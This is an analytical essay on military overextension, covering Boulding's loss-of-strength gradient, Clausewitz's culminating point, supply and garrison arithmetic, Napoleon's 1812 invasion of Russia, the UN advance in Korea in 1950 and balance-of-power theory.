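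Suppose two countries, A and B, lie a distance *D* apart, with home strengths *a* and *b*, and both lose *s* per kilometre. At a distance *x* from A, A's strength is *a* − *sx* and B's is *b* − *s*(*D* − *x*). These are equal when

*x* = *D*/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2*s*.

If the two are equally strong at home, the boundary lies halfway between them. Otherwise it lies nearer the weaker one. A can overrun B if A is still the stronger when it reaches B's home, that is, if *a* − *sD* is greater than *b*. If A cannot do this, B can survive whatever A decides to do, which Boulding called unconditional viability.

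For example, let A have a strength of 100 and B 80, with 2,000 km between them, and let each lose 2 units for every 100 km from home. They are equal 1,500 km from A, where each has a strength of 70. At B's home A would have only 60 against 80, so B is safe. A could overrun B if it raised its home strength above 120 or cut its losses below 1 unit per 100 km. It could also do so from a base more than halfway to B, if its forces there were as strong as at home. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, write that Boulding drew a similar conclusion about the Cold War, that the United States would gain more by stationing forces in Europe than by adding to its total power. The base in the example is idealised, however, because an army also has to supply and guard a real one.

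The straight line is also a simplification. In the truck table, deliveries fall by 1,000 tonnes a day between 150 and 300 km, but by only 500 tonnes a day over the next 300 km. Strength is also hard to measure. Pickering notes that Boulding thought in 1962 that constructing a measure was difficult but possible, but by 1989 considered it "virtually impossible".

Demarest and colleagues connect the gradient directly with Clausewitz's culminating point, which they identify as the point beyond which it would be imprudent to go on. They call the distance to that point the risk distance. In Boulding's model, A's risk distance would be 1,500 km.

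The economist Thomas Schelling had seen a difficulty with this half a century earlier. In *War Without Pain, and Other Models* (1963), a review of Boulding's book, he pointed out that Clausewitz's overextended offensive ends in a reversal, whereas Boulding's model produces a stable frontier. In the model, strength depends only on where an army is, so an army that goes 200 km too far can walk back 200 km and be as strong as before. Clausewitz's attacker has lost men and cannot get them back by retreating. Schelling also objected that Boulding left out uncertainty, so nobody in his model could overreach by mistake.

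Rommel's campaign had both patterns. His army recovered quickly in the winter of 1941–42 after falling back towards its supplies, as Boulding's model would predict. In the autumn of 1942 the British destroyed most of his armour, and according to Schreiber he could not form another organised defence until he was nearly 1,000 miles further west.

### Whether distance still matters

Ships and aircraft move goods much more cheaply than trucks, which could flatten the gradient. Boulding himself later argued that easier transport and long-range missiles had made it less relevant. Schelling's review contains a partial answer, which is to measure distance by the cost of transport instead of in miles. The gradient then still holds, but a distant country with a good port may be closer than a neighbour across a mountain range.

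Cheap transport also ends where the ship or aircraft unloads. Supplies crossed from Italy to Libya fairly easily in most months, and Rommel's worst difficulties began at the dock. Demarest and colleagues give a more recent example from southern Afghanistan, though they admit it comes from office talk they cannot document. An American soldier's lunch there, trucked from the Pakistani port of Karachi, might have cost about $130, of which perhaps $20 went to the Taliban along the way. A Taliban fighter's lunch cost perhaps $10.

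A flatter gradient would favor strong countries, because distance protects weak countries from them and cheaper transport would take away some of that protection. If *s* were zero, A could overrun B whenever *a* was even slightly greater than *b*.

Statistical evidence shows that countries far apart still fight less. Pickering analysed 553,274 yearly observations of pairs of countries between 1946 and 2001, and the pair was at war in 294 of them. War was less likely at greater distances on all five measures of distance he tried. His estimates imply that the odds of war are about 27 per cent lower for each extra 1,000 km between two countries' nearest points. When lesser military disputes are included, nearby pairs were between 4 and 33 times as likely to be in conflict as distant pairs, depending on the measure. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, concludes that the size of two countries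 and the distance between them predict conflict better than anything else about the pair.

This supports Boulding only indirectly. Neighbours have borders to quarrel over and more dealings with each other, so they would probably fight more often even if armies lost no strength on the march. Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, derives a prediction closer to the model. Two sides should fight where their strengths are about equal, because a side that is clearly weaker even at home should give in without a battle. In a civil war, a stronger government should therefore face its rebels further from the capital. Like the gradient, this prediction concerns where people fight, and common borders cannot explain the result of testing it.

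Laboratory experiments can isolate the mechanism, though only on a very small scale. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extended Boulding's model and tested it as a game with human players. The players more often ended up with exclusive territories when the fixed cost of entering a conflict was higher, as the model predicts. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that research on whether equal or unequal power leads to conflict generally leaves out the gradient. The omission matters because two countries with equal strength at home can be very unequal at the place where they would fight.

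### Railways, depots and pauses

An army can move its supply limit forward by extending its railway. Suppose it advances 15 km a day, its engineers repair 5 km of track a day, and its trucks or carts can supply it up to 150 km from the railhead. The gap grows by 10 km a day, so after 15 days and 225 km the army has to stop. The railway then needs 30 days to catch up. Over the 45 days, the army has averaged 5 km a day, the same speed as the repairs.

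Marching faster does not change this average. At 30 km a day, the army would outrun the railway sooner and have to stop after 6 days and 180 km. But if the engineers could repair 10 km of track a day instead of 5, the army could go 450 km at its original pace before stopping. Over a long campaign, railway troops may therefore extend an advance more than faster divisions would.

In the summer of 1920 the Red Army advanced about 500 km in six weeks, from Belarus to the outskirts of Warsaw. At the invented rates above, an army would have reached its limit less than halfway there. The Soviet troops kept going on what they could carry or find, and arrived tired and short of supplies to face an enemy that had retreated to its own railways. The historian Janusz Odziemkowski stresses that trains were decisive in moving and supplying the Polish army.

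The Poles also used the retreat to regroup. During July they had no reserves except some independent battalions, according to General Władysław Sikorski, whose account appears in Pygmy Wars' *Reorganisation of the Eastern Front, the Battle of the Vistula*. An order of 6 August moved the battle back to the middle Vistula and rearranged the army for it. Ten days later the Poles struck the exposed Soviet flank, and the Red Army's front collapsed.

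Soviet officers spent much of the next decade working out how to avoid another such defeat. They developed the idea of successive operations, a planned series of offensives in which each begins before the enemy has recovered from the last. Triandafillov (1929) gave the idea one of its fullest treatments in *The Nature of the Operations of Modern Armies*. According to Weapons and Warfare, he started with the material basis of armies and their weapons, using data from the 1920s, and only then turned to how to conduct deep operations. This order makes sense if supply decides how many operations can follow one another. Planners who work out supply first can choose where to pause, instead of discovering the limit when the army runs short.

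A pause also lets an army build up stocks. Suppose two divisions stand 600 km from their base, where the fleet in the first table delivers 400 tonnes a day. If they need 200 tonnes a day at rest and 624 in battle, nine days of rest save enough for about eight days of attack. At 900 km the fleet delivers only 233 tonnes a day, and the army needs almost twelve days of rest for each day of attack. At 1,000 km the army can save nothing. The two divisions can stay there indefinitely if the enemy leaves them alone, but they could not keep up a defence for long, so by Clausewitz's test they have gone too far.

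Stocks near the front also need protection, and guns used to guard them are not available for the attack. According to a 1942 US War Department text reproduced in Lone Sentry's *Artillery in the Desert*, the British relied more on supply dumps and the Germans more on moving columns, and both had to use artillery to defend them.

The defender also recovers during a pause, so stopping improves an attacker's position only if the attacker recovers faster, and an attacker far from home often does not. Rommel rested and re-equipped his army at El Alamein in the summer of 1942, and about 143,000 tons of supplies reached Libya in July and August. But the British received heavier reinforcements over a far shorter supply line, and Rommel realised too late that he could not rebuild his strength there.

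## The cost of holding what has been taken

As an attacking army advances, it needs more men to guard supply dumps, man garrisons, conduct sieges and patrol roads. These men still belong to the army, but their commander cannot use them in the next battle. Clausewitz writes that unless an attacker began with unusual superiority, it will feel "more and more cramped in its plans". This can happen even to an army that wins every battle with few losses.

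### Freedom of action

An army's freedom of action is the range of things its commander can still choose to do with the troops he has not committed. The number of those troops is a rough measure of it:

freedom of action = total force − committed force.

An attacker has to leave troops in captured territory for as long as it wants to keep that territory. Suppose an army of 200,000 advances along a corridor 100 km wide. Each 100 km of the corridor's length takes 15,000 men to hold, of whom 10,000 protect its sides and 5,000 occupy towns and bridges. The army also raises 5,000 recruits from each 100 km it captures and, for simplicity, loses nobody.

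| Depth (km) | Land held (sq km) | Total force | Committed | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 215,000 | 45,000 | 170,000 |
| 600 | 60,000 | 230,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 |
| 900 | 90,000 | 245,000 | 135,000 | 110,000 |
| 1,200 | 120,000 | 260,000 | 180,000 | 80,000 |

At 900 km the attacker has more land and more soldiers than before, but it can send only 110,000 men into battle, little more than half as many as at the start. If the enemy still has 110,000 men in the field, and a halted attacker again needs to match the enemy's strength, the culminating point is at 900 km. The attacker would gain freedom of action only if each stretch of land supplied more men than were needed to hold it, as some conquests do.

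Subtracting garrisons and besiegers from the attacker's strength leaves out how long they are committed and how many enemy troops they tie down. A commander can recall a garrison from 600 km behind the front, but at 20 km a day it needs a month to arrive, and the enemy may take whatever it was guarding. Some commitments end without a recall, as the siege of Metz did in 1870. If 10,000 guards keep 10,000 enemy soldiers away from the main battle, the attacker's numerical margin there is no smaller than before.

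Clausewitz mentions two signs that an attacker has committed too much. If a siege forces the attacker to suspend its advance, the advance has usually reached its culminating point. The same is probably true if the attacker has to spread out to both sides to protect its rear.

### Flanks and the shape of a conquest

An army's strategic flanks are the country on either side of its line of communication. Clausewitz says they matter little when the army is in its own country, as long as the enemy's are equally exposed. In hostile country, even a small raid on a long, thinly guarded line can achieve something, and it may come from any direction.

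Guarding a line takes more men than raiding it because the raider chooses where to strike. In his chapter on diversions, which are attacks meant to draw enemy troops away from the main front, Clausewitz imagines 1,000 men overrunning an undefended province. The other side has to send considerably more than 1,000 men to protect it. The raider's advantage shrinks as the numbers grow, and Clausewitz thinks 50,000 men can defend a province of moderate size against an equal or even somewhat larger force.

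Suppose the attacker wants to be able to meet any raid by 1,000 men with equal numbers after a march of no more than 10 km. It needs a post of 1,000 men every 20 km along its flanks, or 50 men per kilometre. A corridor 300 km deep has 600 km of flank on its two sides, so it takes 30,000 men to guard. A corridor 900 km deep takes 90,000. Mounted troops who could cover twice the distance in the same time would halve both figures, but the longer corridor would still need three times as many men.

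A compact territory has a shorter border than an elongated one of the same area. The perimeter of a circle of area *A* is 2√(π*A*), so it grows only with the square root of the area. If the conquest is a half-circle whose straight side lies along the conqueror's own frontier, only the curved side is exposed, and its length is √(2π*A*).

| Area held (sq km) | Flanks of a corridor 100 km wide (km) | Border of a circle (km) | Exposed border of a half-circle (km) |
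|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 600 | 614 | 434 |
| 90,000 | 1,800 | 1,063 | 752 |

The corridor and the circle take about the same number of men to guard at first. When the area triples, the corridor needs 60,000 more men and the circle only about 22,000. Their interiors should need similar garrisons, since they have the same area. An attacker that advances on a narrow front therefore runs out of free troops after taking less land than one that expands evenly.

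The comparison changes if the attacker wants to reach a particular place, such as the enemy's capital. A half-circle extending 900 km into the country would have a border of about 2,830 km, and the attacker would have to garrison 14 times as much land as in the corridor. Clausewitz advises an army that hopes to overthrow its enemy to keep only a narrow strip behind it. He opposes advancing with separate armies to protect the wings, because a setback to either would force the centre back too. He considers the danger to the flanks unavoidable and worth attention only when advancing no longer offers any hope. That is reasonable if the enemy gives in soon, but an army that has to wait for peace must guard the whole corridor.

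### Napoleon's army in 1812

Napoleon's army began crossing the Niemen, the river on Russia's western frontier, on 24 June 1812. Clausewitz puts the invading force at 500,000 men in one passage of *On War* and 600,000 in another. He counts 301,000 in the main column, which Napoleon led towards Moscow. At least 200,000 others guarded the flanks and rear, or followed later.

These guards came to include some large armies. Napoleon at first left one corps, under Marshal Oudinot, to face the Russian general Wittgenstein in the north, because he expected a victory over the main Russian army to decide the campaign there too. Wittgenstein attacked, and Napoleon had to send a second corps. Another corps stood before Riga. In the south the Austrian general Schwarzenberg had 50,000 men, and Marshal Victor had 30,000 behind the centre. Together they had almost as many men as Napoleon had in Moscow.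 Sieges required comparatively few of his troops, since according to Clausewitz Riga was almost the only fortress of any importance in the region.

Napoleon's main column shrank chiefly through sickness and straggling. In Book V of *On War*, Clausewitz calculates that it had lost 119,000 men in 52 days and was down to 182,000 by 15 August, when it was at Smolensk. Napoleon had detached 13,500 of the missing men, about a ninth, and at most 10,000 had fallen in action. The other 95,000 or so had fallen sick or straggled. The column therefore lost most of its freedom of action through this loss of men, rather than by committing more and more troops as the army in the invented campaign does.

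The two armies met at Borodino, some 70 miles from Moscow, on 7 September. Clausewitz puts the French at 130,000 men and the Russians at 120,000, although the French had begun the campaign with more than twice the Russian numbers. Most later estimates for the French lie between 120,000 and 160,000. The French lost at least 30,000 men and the Russians at least 40,000. Napoleon kept back the Imperial Guard, his last large reserve, and the Russian army withdrew still able to fight. He entered Moscow a week later, waited there for a peace offer that never came, and left on 19 October.

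Clausewitz suggests that the Russians might have exploited Napoleon's shortage of free troops even better by retreating from Smolensk towards Kaluga, south-west of Moscow, instead of along the Moscow road. Napoleon, who had 160,000 men at this point by Clausewitz's count, would then have had to follow them or divide his army. If he had sent 40,000 men to take Moscow, he would have had no more than 90,000 left by the time he fought the Russians, who would have had about 120,000. Clausewitz admits that the Russians had no such plan. They stayed on the Moscow road because their supplies and reinforcements were coming along it, and they retreated each time because they thought they were too weak to fight.

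When the retreating French crossed the Berezina river in late November, about 36,000 of them could still fight, and at least 40,000 stragglers were with them. The Russians had reached the river first and meant to cut them off, but the French broke through with very heavy losses.

The best-known picture of these losses is a chart that Charles-Joseph Minard, a retired French engineer, published in 1869. He drew the army as a band that gets narrower as the number of men falls. According to Brilliant Maps, it starts at 422,000 men and ends at 10,000. His figures differ from Clausewitz's mainly at the beginning and the end:

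| Stage | Clausewitz | Minard |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the Niemen | 301,000 in the main column | 422,000 |
| Vitebsk | 250,000 | 175,000 |
| Smolensk | 182,000 | 145,000 |
| Borodino | 130,000 | 127,100 |
| Moscow | about 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Return | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The starting figures cover different groups of men. Minard includes 82,000 who soon branched off to the north, leaving 340,000 on the road to Moscow. masswerk's *Observing Minard Observing Napoléon* notes that modern estimates of the force that entered Russia are somewhat higher than his, in the 450,000s or even the 480,000s. Totals of 600,000 or more probably include the troops who followed during the campaign. The figures for the return differ for a similar reason. Clausewitz's 50,000 came back under Schwarzenberg and two other commanders who had served on the flanks, whereas Minard mostly followed the men who had taken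 the Moscow road.

The gap at Vitebsk, which the French reached about five weeks into the campaign, is harder to explain. Minard's figure implies that the army had already suffered most of its losses by then, while Clausewitz's implies that it was still losing men very quickly between Vitebsk and Smolensk. Chez Voilà's *13 facts you didn’t know about the Minard map* points out that Minard drew the troops of Jérôme Bonaparte and Marshal Davout as if they had always marched with the main army, although they rejoined it only around Orsha and Vitebsk. This simplification would make his band too wide before Vitebsk, so it cannot explain his lower figure there. Minard did not claim much precision. Age of Revolution's *Flow Map of Napoleon’s Invasion of Russia* quotes his remark that numbers were better for expressing statistical results, and that he wanted to convey relations quickly to the eye.

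The chart can also mislead readers about how much holding territory weakened Napoleon's army. The band narrows both when a garrison is left behind and when a column of sick men is, but a commander can recall the garrison.

### What the graves at Vilnius add

Many of the survivors reached Vilnius in December 1812 and died there. A mass grave found in the city in 2001 held more than 3,000 bodies, and two research groups have tested the soldiers' teeth for DNA from disease-causing bacteria.

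Didier Raoult and his colleagues published the first results in 2006, using a sensitive method that copies chosen pieces of DNA until there is enough to detect. *Head lice as vectors of pathogenic microorganisms* reports that they found traces of typhus in 4 of 72 teeth, and traces of trench fever in 10 teeth and 3 lice. Body lice spread both diseases. *Historic and Prehistoric Epidemics* reports that up to a third of the soldiers had one or both infections.

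Barbieri (2025), in *Paratyphoid Fever and Relapsing Fever in 1812 Napoleon's Devastated Army* (*Current Biology*), searched more broadly for pathogens in 13 soldiers from the same site. The team sequenced whatever DNA had survived in one tooth from each man and compared it with the genomes of known microbes. Four of the men had paratyphoid fever, which spreads through contaminated food and water. One had relapsing fever, another disease carried by lice, and one of the paratyphoid cases may have had it too.

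The paratyphoid fragments were few, between 34 and 968 per man, but they matched the paratyphoid bacterium better than its close relatives. The evidence for the second case of relapsing fever is much weaker, because only about 20 fragments clearly belonged to the bacterium that causes it.

Barbieri's team found no typhus, but that does not show the army was free of it. Old DNA decays, and the team's method can miss bacteria that the earlier method would detect. The sample was also very small. If one man in ten in the grave had typhus, a perfect test on 13 men chosen at random would miss it about a quarter of the time. The team thinks the 2006 study matched too little DNA to settle the matter either.

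The same caution applies to paratyphoid. Even if the 13 were a random sample, four cases would be compatible with an infection rate of about 9 to 61 per cent among the men in the grave. Barbieri concludes that a combination of exhaustion, cold and several diseases probably killed these soldiers. An army doctor, J. R. L. de Kirckhoff, described typhus, dysentery and widespread diarrhoea at the time, and blamed the diarrhoea partly on barrels of salted beets the men found in houses along the road. His account would fit paratyphoid, but also several other illnesses.

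All these men died at the end of the retreat, so their teeth help explain why so few of the invaders got home, but not what was wrong with the 95,000 who had dropped out of the main column by mid-August.

### Whether Napoleon went too far

According to Clausewitz, most of Napoleon's critics thought he should have stopped in Lithuania and secured his position there before going further. Clausewitz disagreed. He thought stopping would have left Napoleon facing a miserable winter on the defensive, and that the same critics would then have asked why he had not marched on an undefended Moscow. He accused them of condemning a plan they would have called splendid if it had worked.

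Clausewitz's own explanation starts from the number of troops needed to hold territory. Neither Napoleon's 500,000 men nor the forces of any other European state could have occupied Russia, so Napoleon could win only by frightening or dividing its government into making peace. To do that, he had to destroy the Russian army as well as take Moscow, and Clausewitz says that doing both would have made peace as certain as such things can be. Because Napoleon failed to destroy the army at the right time, his conquests became useless and then fatal. On this view, once he had decided to invade, he had to go as far as Moscow.

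Clausewitz did find fault with how Napoleon carried out the plan. He thought Napoleon had started too late in the year, wasted lives in his attacks, neglected his supplies and his line of retreat, and stayed too long in Moscow. In *The Campaign of 1812 in Russia*, his separate history of the war, he writes that Napoleon reached Moscow with 90,000 men and should have had 200,000, which would have been possible if Napoleon had taken better care of his army.

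His figures make this hard to believe. After its detachments the main column had 287,500 men, and it lost about 10,000 in action before Smolensk and at least 30,000 at Borodino. To reach Moscow with 200,000, it could have lost at most about 47,000 other men in 82 days, or fewer than 600 a day. Up to Smolensk it was losing about 1,800 a day to sickness and straggling. Napoleon would have had to cut these losses by two thirds, in a thinly cultivated country where the retreating Russians had first use of the food.

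Clausewitz also supports the view that the scale of the plan doomed it. He argues in Book VI that a bigger army is harder to feed and shelter, and that its men tire sooner because every daily task takes longer. But he also says that one might march on Moscow with 500,000 men and could not do it with 50,000, however weak the enemy was. An army large enough to reach Moscow would therefore lose a great many men on the way because of its size. Moscow is about 900 km from the Niemen, the same depth as the longer corridor in the example. At 50 men per kilometre, the flanks of the route alone would have needed as many guards as Napoleon had soldiers in the city.

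Clausewitz is also not quite consistent about why the campaign failed. In one chapter he treats peace as almost certain if Napoleon had destroyed the Russian army. In another he writes that the campaign could not succeed because the government remained firm and the people loyal. Both can be true only if losing the army would have broken the government's resolve. Losing Moscow did not break it, which is some evidence that losing the army would not have either, though a government that still has an army can more easily refuse terms.

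Clausewitz is probably right that stopping in Lithuania would not have won the war. But he treats Napoleon's failure to destroy the Russian army as too separate from the size of the country. The Russians could keep refusing battle because they had hundreds of miles to retreat into, and by the time they fought at Borodino, Napoleon had lost nearly all his advantage in numbers.

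## Resistance and outside intervention

Two of the factors on Clausewitz's list, the defender's greater efforts and the arrival of outside help, depend on other people's decisions, so they can move the culminating point suddenly. In the invented example with a steady defender, the attacker still had 40,000 more men than the defender after 300 km. If a neighbour then sends the defender 60,000 men, the attacker has 20,000 fewer than the defender and has passed its culminating point without advancing any further.

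### Clausewitz's conditions

In his chapter on diversions, Clausewitz describes how an invasion can stiffen resistance. When an invader enters a district that the war has not yet reached, the most capable local officials use every extraordinary means of defence, and the result can come close to a people's war. He thought the English landings in North Holland in 1799 and on the Dutch island of Walcheren in 1809 had increased total French resistance. On this view, some of the forces an attacker has to fight would have stayed at home if it had not invaded.

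Resistance also depends on whose land the attacker holds. An army that halts on its enemy's own soil gives the enemy a strong reason to attack it. Clausewitz remarks that the Austrian commander Daun left Frederick the Great in peace in Silesia and Saxony, but would never have done so in Bohemia, which was Austrian territory.

He argues that outsiders' response depends on the size of the state under attack. When a conqueror defeats a great state with smaller allies, they usually desert it, and the conqueror gets stronger with every blow. A small state finds protectors much sooner once its existence is in danger, and even states that helped to defeat it may switch sides to save it. He does not explain this difference, but small allies often follow a great state out of fear or for protection, and a beaten state inspires less fear and offers less protection. Neighbours may help a small state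 because its disappearance could bring the conqueror to their own borders.

Napoleon's fall fits the rule well. Prussia and Austria had supplied troops for his invasion of Russia, but by August 1813 both were at war with him. Poland is a poor fit, because it ceased to exist as a state in 1795 when the powers that might have protected it divided it among themselves.

### Korea in 1950: the decision to go north

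North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950 and by August had confined the defenders to the south-east of the peninsula, around the port of Pusan. On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, landed nearly 70,000 men at Inchon, 150 miles behind the North Korean lines. His Eighth Army then broke out of the Pusan perimeter. Within about a week the North Koreans in the south were no longer an effective army, according to Gammons's *The UN Offensive*.

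MacArthur's forces could now restore the old border at the 38th parallel and stop, as the National Security Council advised President Truman. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to destroy the North Korean army so that it could not attack again, and Truman sided with them. On 27 September the Joint Chiefs ordered MacArthur to cross the parallel, provided that no Chinese or Soviet forces had entered North Korea or threatened to. He was also to unite the country if he could, which expanded the war's aim from rescuing South Korea to abolishing the North Korean state.

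South Korean troops crossed into North Korea on 30 September and American troops on 9 October. They entered Pyongyang, the capital, on 19 October. Five days later the Eighth Army had its headquarters there, 320 miles north of the lines it had struggled to hold less than six weeks before. A South Korean platoon soon reached the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border.

### The Chinese warnings

China had begun preparing long before this. According to *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001), China decided in early July to move its most experienced field army to the border. On 4 August Mao Zedong told the Politburo that an American victory in Korea would threaten China.

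Beijing had no relations with Washington, so it sent its warnings through third countries. Kirk (1950), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, passed on a report from K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Beijing. Panikkar had found that Chinese leaders believed that if American forces entered North Korea, their real aim would be to carry the war into China and restore Chiang Kai-shek, whom the Communists had driven out a year earlier.

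On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned Panikkar. According to the summary of the History and Public Policy Program's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou said that China would "take charge of the issue" if American soldiers crossed the parallel. The State Department understood him to mean troops. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that China would send forces across the frontier, but not if only South Koreans crossed. Taken literally, Zhou's warning was the threat that, under MacArthur's orders, was a reason to stop. It came six days before American troops crossed the parallel.

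It is harder to say whether stopping would have kept China out. Rose writes that Mao cabled Stalin on 2 October that China would intervene. But a Soviet telegram of 3 October in the archive of the Wilson Center (1950) quotes Mao as saying that China had planned to send several divisions and had since reconsidered. The cable Rose describes may be a draft that Mao never sent. Stalin then declined to provide air cover, and on 13 October the Chinese Politburo decided to go ahead without it. Mao (1950) reported in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* that the decision was unanimous. China's leaders were evidently still hesitating in early October. Their hesitation and the exception for South Korean troops suggest that the American advance was decisive, though China's preparations in July and August leave room for doubt.

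American officials mostly discounted the warnings. The CIA thought that Moscow controlled Chinese policy and did not want a world war, so on 12 October it judged full-scale intervention in 1950 improbable. Two days later MacArthur's intelligence staff put the Chinese declarations "in a category of diplomatic blackmail". His headquarters also thought China had missed its best chance to intervene, in the summer, when the UN army was trapped around Pusan. In *A Personal Perspective*, Patton (2002), who had worked on the subject in the early 1950s, calls Rose's article unbalanced and unjust to the analysts. Others could also have noticed the danger, and MacArthur had restricted the analysts' work. According to Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu*, he did not allow the CIA to have a representative in Tokyo or help prepare the Eighth Army's estimates.

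On 15 October Truman met MacArthur on Wake Island and asked about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference. "Very little," MacArthur answered, according to the notes of the meeting. He thought China could get only 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu, and that his aircraft would slaughter them if they came south. He later disputed the notes and said he had called his opinion speculative. *The Big Question*, Roy Appleman's chapter in the U.S. Army's official history, estimates that about 120,000 Chinese soldiers were by then across the river, crossing it, or on their way to the crossing points.

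### The November offensive and the retreat

The Chinese first attacked on 25 October. On the night of 1 November, at Unsan, 60 miles north of Pyongyang, they overran much of an American cavalry regiment, which lost more than 800 men. On 6 November they broke contact and vanished into the hills.

UN commanders took the quiet as a sign that the intervention was small, perhaps meant only to protect the power stations near the border. Their evidence was poor because the Chinese hid well. Whole armies used code names that made them look like much smaller units. The troops marched at night and lay camouflaged by day, and UN aircraft found none of these formations before they made contact. Prisoners told their interrogators about large Chinese forces, but MacArthur's staff dismissed the first accounts as "unconfirmed and thereby unaccepted". By 24 November the UN command believed there were 60,000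 to 70,000 Chinese in Korea, when there were about 300,000.

The Eighth Army was attacking northwards from the Ch'ongch'on river, 50 miles beyond Pyongyang, when the Chinese struck back on the night of 25 November. By noon the next day the South Korean corps on the army's right had collapsed, and by the afternoon of 28 November the whole army was in retreat. Stewart, in *The Chinese Intervention*, puts the American 2nd Division's losses at almost 4,500 men in the second half of November, nearly a third of its strength.

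East of the mountains, the separate X Corps also had to retreat. Chinese divisions attacked it on both sides of the Chosin reservoir on 27 November. One army task force of 2,500 men lost 1,000. The 1st Marine Division fought its way more than 50 miles to the port of Hungnam, where ships had taken off 105,000 troops by Christmas Eve. By then the Eighth Army was on the Imjin river, some 95 miles south of Pyongyang and close to the pre-war border.

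### What supply explains and what China explains

Supply shortages slowed the UN advance, but they cannot be the main cause of the retreat that followed. The Eighth Army needed 3,000 tons a day to defend itself and 4,000 to attack, and it did not reach the higher figure until about 20 November, with a quarter of the tonnage arriving by air. Its commander, General Walton Walker, had meant to attack on 15 November and had to wait until the 24th. Two days before the attack, however, he reported that the supply problem was solved, and the retreat began within a week. Nor did the delay give the Chinese time to assemble, since large units of their last army group were at the reservoir by 13 November.

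Against North Korea alone, the attack would probably have reached the Yalu without culminating. Stewart counts about 425,000 UN ground combat troops in early November, facing two North Korean corps with about five weak divisions and two depleted brigades in action. China added 300,000 men to the defending side in about a month, which, in the terms of the invented campaigns, changed the defender from collapsing to growing.

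The UN forces were defeated quickly even though, on paper, they still outnumbered the Chinese. They were badly placed to use their strength because the Taebaek mountains separated the two halves of the army. In mid-November the Marines on the left of X Corps were 80 miles from the nearest Eighth Army unit. Their commander, Oliver Smith, distrusted his orders to hurry, so he kept his division together, guarded the high ground along his road and built an airfield on the way. His division suffered heavily but was still able to fight afterward, which is good evidence that the dispersal made the disaster elsewhere worse.

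The victors had also begun to relax, as Clausewitz warned they would. At Wake Island, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked when MacArthur could spare a division for Europe. According to Korean War Online's *The Forces and the Plans*, the army had started moving major units out of Korea, and officials were preparing to reduce or cancel contributions from other countries, when China intervened.

Supply mattered more in the Chinese campaign that followed. The Chinese did not immediately pursue the Eighth Army, partly because they had to refit and resupply their own troops. They took Seoul in early January 1951, but they too had gone further than they could sustain, and their last great offensive failed that May.

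### Do other states usually resist?

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states should often do what China did. Defense Priorities (2024), following the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, starts from the premises that states have no government above them and want at least to survive and stay independent. If one state becomes strong enough to dominate the rest, the others should therefore arm or form alliances against it, even if they don't care about the state it attacks, because they could be next.

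Stephen Walt amended the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threats rather than against power alone, and that a threat depends on a state's total strength, closeness, ability to attack and apparent intentions. This version fits Korea better. The United States was hardly stronger in October 1950 than it had been in June, but its army was much closer to China and seemed intent on advancing further. The amendment's weakness is that intentions are easy to fill in afterwards, by inferring whether a state felt threatened from whether it resisted. Kirk's telegram helps because it records what China's leaders were said to fear before they acted.

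Historical evidence suggests that balancing is not automatic. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight international systems covering more than 2,000 years, most of them outside modern Europe, and found no general tendency towards balance. Threatened states often failed to combine, were slow to copy the conqueror's methods, or were unsure who the real threat was. Where no single state took over, it was often because a conqueror could not administer what it had won, or because new states from outside had joined the system.

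Ancient China is the starkest case of resistance failing to stop an expanding state. *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (Hui 2007), a chapter in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), covers this case. The state of Qin had six major rivals, which formed alliances against it several times. Qin bribed and divided them, then conquered all six, one after another, between 230 and 221 BC.

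A balance-of-power theorist can reply that states may try to balance and still lose. This reply keeps the claim about states' motives but gives up the prediction that power will end up balanced. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva post by the author of a long review of this literature, similarly concludes that the stronger versions of the theory do not fit the evidence, but that a weak one might if it stops predicting balanced outcomes.

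Some states instead join the stronger side, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Walt expected this mainly from weak states with a powerful neighbour and no allies within reach. Randall Schweller argued in the 1990s that states also do it for profit. Italy, for example, declared war on France on 10 June 1940, when the French army was already collapsing. Success can therefore bring a conqueror allies as well as enemies, which is consistent with Clausewitz's list of gains.

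### Hirshleifer's paradox of power

Even without allies, a weaker side may do better than its resources suggest. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contestants often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight.

In a simple version of his model, two sides each divide a fixed stock of resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts determine how they split it. Each side knows the other's resources and divides its own to get the largest income. A side with a small share gains the most from fighting, because it can still win most of the pool. A side with a large share has less left to win, and every unit it moves from production to fighting shrinks a pool that is mostly its own.

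The result depends on decisiveness, Hirshleifer's term for how strongly extra effort tilts the outcome. If one side puts twice as much into fighting as its rival, its share is twice the rival's at a decisiveness of 1 and 16 times the rival's at 4. The resource figures below are invented, and each pair lists the richer side first.

| Resources | Decisiveness | Spent on fighting | Left in the pool | Final incomes |
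|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 1 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| 80 and 20 | 1 | 24.7 and 20 | 55.3 | 30.6 and 24.7 |
| 80 and 20 | 4 | 30.6 and 20 | 49.4 | 41.8 and 7.6 |

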